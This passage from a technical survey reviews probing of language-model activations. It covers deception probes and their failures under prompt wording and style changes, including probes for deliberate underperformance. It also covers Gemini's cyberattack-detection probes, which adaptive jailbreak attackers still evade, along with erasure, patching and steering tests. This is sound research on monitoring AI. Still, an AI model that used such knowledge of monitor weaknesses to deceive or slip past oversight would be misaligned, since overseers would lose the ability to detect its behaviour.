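Deception is harder to test than truth because researchers usually have to induce it, and how they induce it can determine what the probe learns. Natarajan and colleagues analyzed probes on Gemma 2 9B, then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. On Llama, the wording of the system prompts explained 71.0% of the variance in performance, almost the same as the 70.6% on Gemma, and the layer explained only 5.8%.

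The researchers then looked for better prompts, including 23 pairs based on a list of deception types and related controls. The single pair that did best on validation data raised the mean AUROC across ten data sets only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each data set raised the mean to 0.797. On one MASK data set, a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. For deliberate underperformance, a pair about concealment did best, but it raised AUROC only from 0.518 to 0.657.

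Natarajan and colleagues chose each pair by its score on the test data, so the 0.797 is an upper limit rather than a result to expect in use. In their experiments on synthetic data, probes matched to a known type of deception often beat the standard one. They therefore advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

#### Changes of style

A probe can also fail when the kind of deception stays the same and only the style changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested this by asking models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk, formal prose or sarcasm. The probe for Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.993 on ordinary answers but averaged 0.485 across the eight styles, which is no better than chance.

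The next experiment added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The average on the unseen styles was 0.983. It is tempting to credit the whole rise from 0.485 to 0.983 to the varied training data, but the two experiments used different layers:

| Unseen style | Plain training, layer 27 | Plain training, layer 34 | Varied training, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
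| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

At layer 34, the probe trained only on ordinary answers already averaged 0.921. Training on varied answers removed most of the remaining errors, especially for sarcasm, but most of the improvement over the first experiment had another cause, apparently the change of layer. This also weakens the paper's conclusion that narrow training data caused the collapse.

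The improved probe may still not detect deception itself. Depending on the model, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had been told to produce a falsehood but hadn't. A plainly trained probe did about equally well whether the answer was false or correct. For the 27B model, its AUROC was 1.000 when the model had lied and 0.998 when it had answered correctly. The probe must therefore detect something about being under a deceptive instruction, which could be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the prompt. Adding styles doesn't help to distinguish the two, since every deceptive example still follows a deceptive prompt. Distinguishing them would require examples in which a model deceives without being told to.

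The same limit applies to the instructed pairs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, although their probe did transfer to some situations without such instructions. Restricting the probe that Yoo and Skapars examined to selected components improved its transfer, so the problem was partly the direction the probe learned in training.

### Grammaticality and language proficiency

Two studies of language show how different the outcome can be for other variables. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested whether a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences also works for a different kind of error. The study used difference-of-means probes on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

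In their main transfer test, they trained a probe on each of 40 English data sets, which cover errors such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, and tested it on all 40. They counted a pair of training and test sets as successful if the probe was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. When probes were applied at the end of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding pairs with the same type of error in both sets lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average.

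Grammatical sentences also tend to be more probable and more plausible, so the probes could have detected probability or plausibility instead of grammaticality. Li and Kim tested for reliance on probability by training on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should have failed after this training, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Testing on implausible sentences instead of plausible ones lowered accuracy by about 1 point on average.

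They also subtracted from the probe's direction θ whatever it shared with a direction φ for properties such as plausibility or truth:

new direction = θ − [(θ · φ) / (φ · φ)] × φ

The resulting probes worked almost as well as the originals. When φ was instead an average of directions from other grammaticality data sets, the probes no longer separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Together, these tests are good evidence for a shared grammatical direction, at least in the larger models.

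The signal is broad but not strong. In the five best models, successful probes were right only about 67% of the time on English sentences. In the Llama models, probes trained on English worked on other languages nearly as often as probes trained on those languages, but they worked much less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

#### A failure across collections of essays

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tried to predict how well essay writers knew the language they were writing in. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections, with each essay assigned a level on a standard European scale, and probed seven models that turn texts into vectors. They measured agreement between predicted and assigned levels with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises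 large errors more than small ones. The baseline used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words.

| Test essays | Probes, average | Length baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same nine collections | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

On a new collection, the probes lost about 35% of their score and most of their advantage over the baseline. This is the stricter test described above, because each probe was trained on eight varied collections and tested on the ninth. Choosing the probe that scored best on familiar collections wouldn't have helped much. That probe scored 0.740 on familiar collections but 0.473 on new ones, while a linear probe on a much smaller model scored 0.640 and 0.520.

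A probe could use the collection an essay came from as a shortcut to its level. In the Italian collection, for example, 96% of the essays were at two neighbouring levels, so identifying the collection was enough to predict the level fairly well. This shortcut doesn't work on a collection the probe wasn't trained on.

But some of the drop may not be caused by the probes. The length baseline also lost about a quarter of its score. Agreement is harder to achieve when nearly all essays are at similar levels, and the collections assigned levels in different ways, from averaging several raters' scores to using the course a student attended. Even a perfect measure of proficiency might therefore score well below 1 on a new collection. The results show that these probes are unreliable for new groups of learners, but the models may still have a general representation of proficiency.

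### Probes in Gemini

A deployed probe constantly receives new kinds of data and has to work at a fixed threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to detect because many harmless ones, such as those from people defending a network, look very similar. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

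The researchers trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and conversations with several turns. They kept long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and automatically generated attacks for the test. They set the threshold on separate data so that it wouldn't be tuned to the test.

Long prompts were a particular problem. Training on them would have taken more than ten times the resources, so Kramár and colleagues looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. An attention probe averages token scores with learned weights, and each token's weight depends on how many others there are. Suppose a harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. It has 43% of the total weight in a prompt of 200 tokens, but only 0.15% in a prompt of 100,000. Attention probes also raised too many false alarms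 on long prompts.

Their alternative, MultiMax, has several scoring vectors. It takes the highest token score for each vector and adds these up:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here v_h is a scoring vector and y_j is the activation of token j after a small neural network transforms it. As in the earlier pooling example, taking the maximum keeps harmless tokens from diluting a high score. Another version averages scores within windows of ten tokens before taking the maximum. MultiMax was more accurate on long prompts than earlier designs, but Kramár and colleagues found that broad generalisation also required varied training data.

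The researchers combined the probe with a language model. A prompt passes if its probe score is below a lower threshold and counts as an attack if its score is above an upper one. Prompts in between go to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model because it uses activations that already exist.

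These methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. These attackers can keep searching for inputs on which the probe fails, so good results on a fixed set of attacks don't guarantee protection against adaptive attackers.

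## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

The cyberattack probes in Gemini only have to detect attacks correctly, but a claim about how a model reaches its answers needs evidence that the model uses the variable the probe reads. Even high accuracy on new kinds of data can't provide that evidence, because networks also encode information that doesn't affect their output.

### Information the task does not need

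Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with small networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for the task, they kept only the sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs can't use tense to tell the answers apart. They built similar collections in which every subject, or every direct object, was singular. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally many ordinary pairs, and then probed all the networks for the three properties. These are the probes' accuracies for one network design, where guessing gives 50%:

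| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% |

In the other three designs, the two figures differed by at most 2.6 percentage points. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network's task required the property.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. With random initial vectors in the same design, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

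Ravichander and colleagues gave a network the artificial task of deciding whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe detected it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information, so large language models may encode a lot of it.

### The derivative along a concept direction

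TCAV, a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measures how a network's output responds to a very small change in its activations. The user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, along with some random images, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction v. For an image with activation a, the sensitivity of a class to the concept is

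S = ∇h(a) · v

where h is the class's score as a function of the activation. A positive S means that a slight push towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive, so 80 such images out of 100 zebra photographs give a score of 0.8.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. At one layer, they discarded dots as a concept for zebra photographs despite a high score.

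They also tested TCAV in a case where the right answer was roughly known. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the picture mattered more when the captions were less reliable. Fifty people judging from saliency maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

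TCAV tests the direction it receives, which may not be the concept the user had in mind. The network in the earlier example computes muzzle length and snow brightness but answers "wolf" from the muzzle alone, with a score of muzzle − 0.5. The gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so the snow direction (0, 1) correctly gets a sensitivity of 0. The "wolf" probe trained on snowy photographs has the direction (0.24, 0.97). Its sensitivity is positive (0.24) for every photograph, so its TCAV score is 1, the highest possible, even though the direction is mostly snow. The magnitude of the sensitivity would have been a better warning than its sign.

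### Erasing a property

A larger intervention is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) called this *Amnesic Probing*. Removing a direction w of length 1 from an activation h takes a single subtraction:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The activation then has no component along w, but a new probe can often find the property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a probe, removes its directions from the activations, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

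Elazar and colleagues used INLP on BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. They erased one grammatical property at a time from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was 94% before they removed anything, because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict.

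| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
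| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information didn't make BERT's predictions worse. Removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions far more than the control did.

The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, accuracy fell to 4.67% with either kind of removal. Elazar and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that BERT needs grammatical relations, but by their own criterion the experiment with the hidden word provides no evidence for this.

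When the word was hidden, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech hurt BERT's predictions of some words much more than others. Its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Where BERT had predicted "and", it now sometimes predicted a word like "rotate".

A model may still need a property even if erasing it does little damage. When the researchers erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. Later layers had apparently recovered the property from other information, which the linear erasure had left in place.

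### Erasing more than the property

The opposite mistake is also possible, because INLP removes whatever its probes rely on. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the property's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. This happens because training favours a wide margin.

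Suppose a network's activation has one entry for a person's profession and one for gender, and a probe has to predict gender from these four examples:

| Profession | Gender | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| −1 | 3 | (−2, 2) |
| 1 | −3 | (2, −2) |

The sign of the gender entry separates the two classes perfectly, with a smallest margin of 1. But the direction (1, 1) also separates them, and its smallest margin is 1.41, so a classifier trained for the widest margin weights profession as heavily as gender. Removing that direction sets the profession entry of the first two people to 0. A network that uses only profession can no longer classify them, so its accuracy falls, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had been using gender.

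Removing random directions does not protect against this error, because in a space of several hundred dimensions, a few random directions will hardly touch the profession feature. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased label back as an extra input and retrained its output step. In the experiment with visible words, this restored most or all of the lost accuracy. The recovery was weakest for grammatical relations, where accuracy rose from 7.1% to 73.8%, compared with 94% originally. However, Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model could be using the label to make up for the loss of other properties.

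In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, INLP removed more of the features a task needed as those features became more correlated with the erased concept, until the classifier was guessing at random. Even a classifier that hadn't used the concept either started using it or became less accurate.

LEACE, published by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, erases a property in one step. It makes the average activations of the classes equal while changing the activations as little as possible. A linear probe then can't do better than a constant guess. In the earlier example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, LEACE turns each recording into (d, d), which removes the signal and leaves the heartbeat unchanged. INLP first removes the direction (1, −1), which leaves both channels equal to d + s/2. This still contains some of the signal, so INLP then removes the only remaining direction, which also removes the heartbeat.

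LEACE can't separate two variables that are correlated in the data, though. If most wolves stand in snow, equalizing the averages for wolves and huskies also removes the difference in snow. It's better to estimate the erasure from examples in which the animal and the snow vary independently.

### Swapping activations and steering

An erased activation may be unlike anything the model normally computes. In activation patching, researchers instead replace an activation with one the model computed on another input. For example, they run the model on "Paris is in France", record the activation at one layer and token, insert it into a run on "Paris is in Australia", and check whether the model now judges the second statement to be true.

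Swapping the whole activation transfers everything that differs between the two texts. To test a probe's direction w, again of length 1, a researcher can swap only the component along it:

h′ = h₂ + (w·h₁ − w·h₂)w

Here h₁ comes from the first run and h₂ from the second. If this changes the model's answer, the later layers respond to a real difference between the two texts along w.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations, so it doesn't need a second run. Nanda and colleagues intervened on Othello-GPT this way. Their result was unusually convincing because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should be legal after a disc is flipped, and the model's predictions matched. Researchers usually can't predict the output so precisely for a concept like deception.

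#### The normalised indirect effect

A common way to express the size of such effects is the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which compares the change an intervention causes with the difference between real examples. Suppose the model reads a transcript and has to answer whether the assistant in it was deceptive. Let PD be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". Then

NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

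where PD⁻ is the average for honest transcripts, PD⁺ the average for deceptive ones, and PD* the average for honest transcripts under steering.

| Transcripts | P(yes) | P(no) | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.8 |
| Deceptive | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Honest, steered | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

The NIE is (−0.5 + 0.8) / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.25, so steering moved the model's answers a quarter of the way from "honest" to "deceptive". A value of 0 means steering had no effect, a value above 1 means it overshot, and a negative value means it moved the answers the wrong way.

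The NIE can be large simply because the model barely distinguishes the two kinds of transcript. If PD for the deceptive transcripts were −0.7, the same steering effect would give an NIE of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.

### Detecting and steering with the same directions

Earlier studies suggested that logistic regression finds the best directions for detecting a behaviour and difference of means finds the best ones for steering, but they used different models, behaviours and measures. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two estimators on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with three behaviours and three kinds of pooling (last token, mean and learned attention).

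The researchers scaled each direction so that a push of 1 moves the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it. The table shows results on data unlike the training examples, with NIEs for a push of 2:

| Test data | Best detector (AUROC) | NIE, difference of means | NIE, logistic regression with attention | NIE, logistic regression with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | Logistic regression, mean (0.706) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
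| High-stakes conversations | Logistic regression, mean (0.774) | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | Difference of means, last token (0.879) | 0.40 | 0.77 | within 0.07 of 0 |

For deception and high stakes, the results mostly matched the expected pattern, though on a second deception set with only 54 examples, difference of means was also the better detector (0.992 against 0.974). One plausible reason difference of means steers better is the distinction between weights and patterns. A classifier's weights also cancel noise, so adding them to an activation shifts features that the behaviour itself doesn't change.

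The pattern reversed for sycophancy. The researchers attribute this partly to their data, in which the sycophantic and honest replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final answer, such as "5" or "6". Averaging over all tokens dilutes that difference, while a last-token or attention probe can concentrate on it.

Their figures support this explanation. When both estimators used mean pooling, logistic regression still detected sycophancy slightly better (0.825 against 0.802), so pooling accounts for much of the reversal. The researchers never steered with the last-token direction that detected sycophancy best, so we don't know whether it would also have steered best. They also chose the layers using difference of means, which may have favoured that estimator.

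#### Judgement and behaviour

The NIE measures how the model judges a transcript. To see whether steering changes what the model does, the researchers also had it write its own replies. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 24 replies per setting on a scale of 1 to 10, once for the behaviour and once for coherence.

The two measures often disagreed, though nobody checked the ratings against human judgement. On the unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, a push of 2 along the difference of means had an NIE of 1.34 but raised the rating for treating the situation as serious only from 1.67 to 2.38. On the arithmetic questions, a push of 1 raised the sycophancy rating from 1.04 to 9.42 but had an NIE of −0.92. The same direction made the model agree with false claims but less likely to call a transcript sycophantic.

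The high-stakes test data that resembled the training examples also show why an NIE is hard to interpret on its own. On that data, the NIE for the difference of means ranged from −4.30 to 1.57, a spread of 5.87. PD must stay between −1 and 1, so 5.87 times the gap between the two classes can be at most 2. The gap was therefore at most 0.34, which means the model's unsteered answers separated the two kinds of conversation rather weakly.

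#### Large pushes and unused pathways

Strong steering can also make the model incoherent. On the arithmetic questions, steering at strength 2 along the difference of means lowered the coherence rating from 8.17 to 1.00, the worst possible. An NIE of 0.40 at that strength is therefore poor evidence about how the model normally handles sycophancy.

A small change to the wolf network shows how a push can have an effect that never occurs in normal use. Let its score be

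score = muzzle − 0.5 + max(0, snow − 1)

Snow brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the last term is 0 for every photograph and the network never uses snow. A husky with a muzzle length of 0.3 and snow of 0.3 has a score of −0.2. Adding 1.5 to its snow entry raises the entry to 1.8 and the score to 0.6, which changes the answer to "wolf". A researcher who saw only this steering result would conclude that the network recognises wolves by snow, but swapping snow values between real photographs would not change their scores.

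The size of a push should therefore stay within the range that real inputs produce. Pushing along random directions by the same amount can show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model in general. The study of the three behaviours steered only with learned directions, so it has no such control. A researcher can also remove the direction and check whether the behaviour weakens. But when cues are redundant, as in the spam filter where either of two words is enough, removing one has no effect even though the model responds to both. Steering and removal therefore work best together. Even a large change in a probe's score may leave the output unchanged, as the ablations by Palit and colleagues showed for next-word predictions.

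### Removing tree structure from a reasoning model

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, looked for variables more complex than a yes/no property. They gave language models small trees with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. One probe predicted a node's depth in the tree, and another predicted the distance between two nodes. On the largest reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, both probes were more accurate when the model had solved the problem.

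Together the probes defined a space of up to six dimensions. The researchers removed this space from layer 31 and had the model retry the problems it had got right. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six principal components with the most variance over the model's whole chain of reasoning. It fell somewhat more when they removed the top six components of the activations at the node numbers.

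The model evidently depends on something in the space the probes found, but it may not be the tree structure. Before training the probes, the researchers reduced the activations to their ten largest principal components, which held about 90% of the variance at most layers. Any six of those ten dimensions are likely to contain much of the layer's information. A random space drawn from the full activation contains far less, so it is a weak control. Six random dimensions from the same ten would be a fairer comparison.

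Dawes and colleagues also tested primary-school word problems, for which another language model inferred how the reasoning steps depended on each other. Here they compared removing the distance probe's space with removing a random space of the same size:

| Model | Correct answers lost, distance space removed | Correct answers lost, random space removed |
|---|---|---|
| 14B reasoning model | 5.49% | 2.75% |
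| 14B chat model | 33.77% | 6.23% |

The effect in the chat model is large. In the reasoning model, which had answered 91% of 400 problems correctly, the percentages amount to about 20 lost answers compared with 10. Also removing the depth direction reduced the loss to 4.40%, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

On another benchmark, 82 questions asked for the common ancestor of two nodes. The reasoning model originally got 33 of them right. Removing the probes' space left only 17 of those answers correct, while removing a random space left 24. But removing the probes' space also corrected 16 answers that had been wrong. Overall accuracy was therefore unchanged, and accuracy alone would not have shown that the removal changed the outcome on 32 questions.
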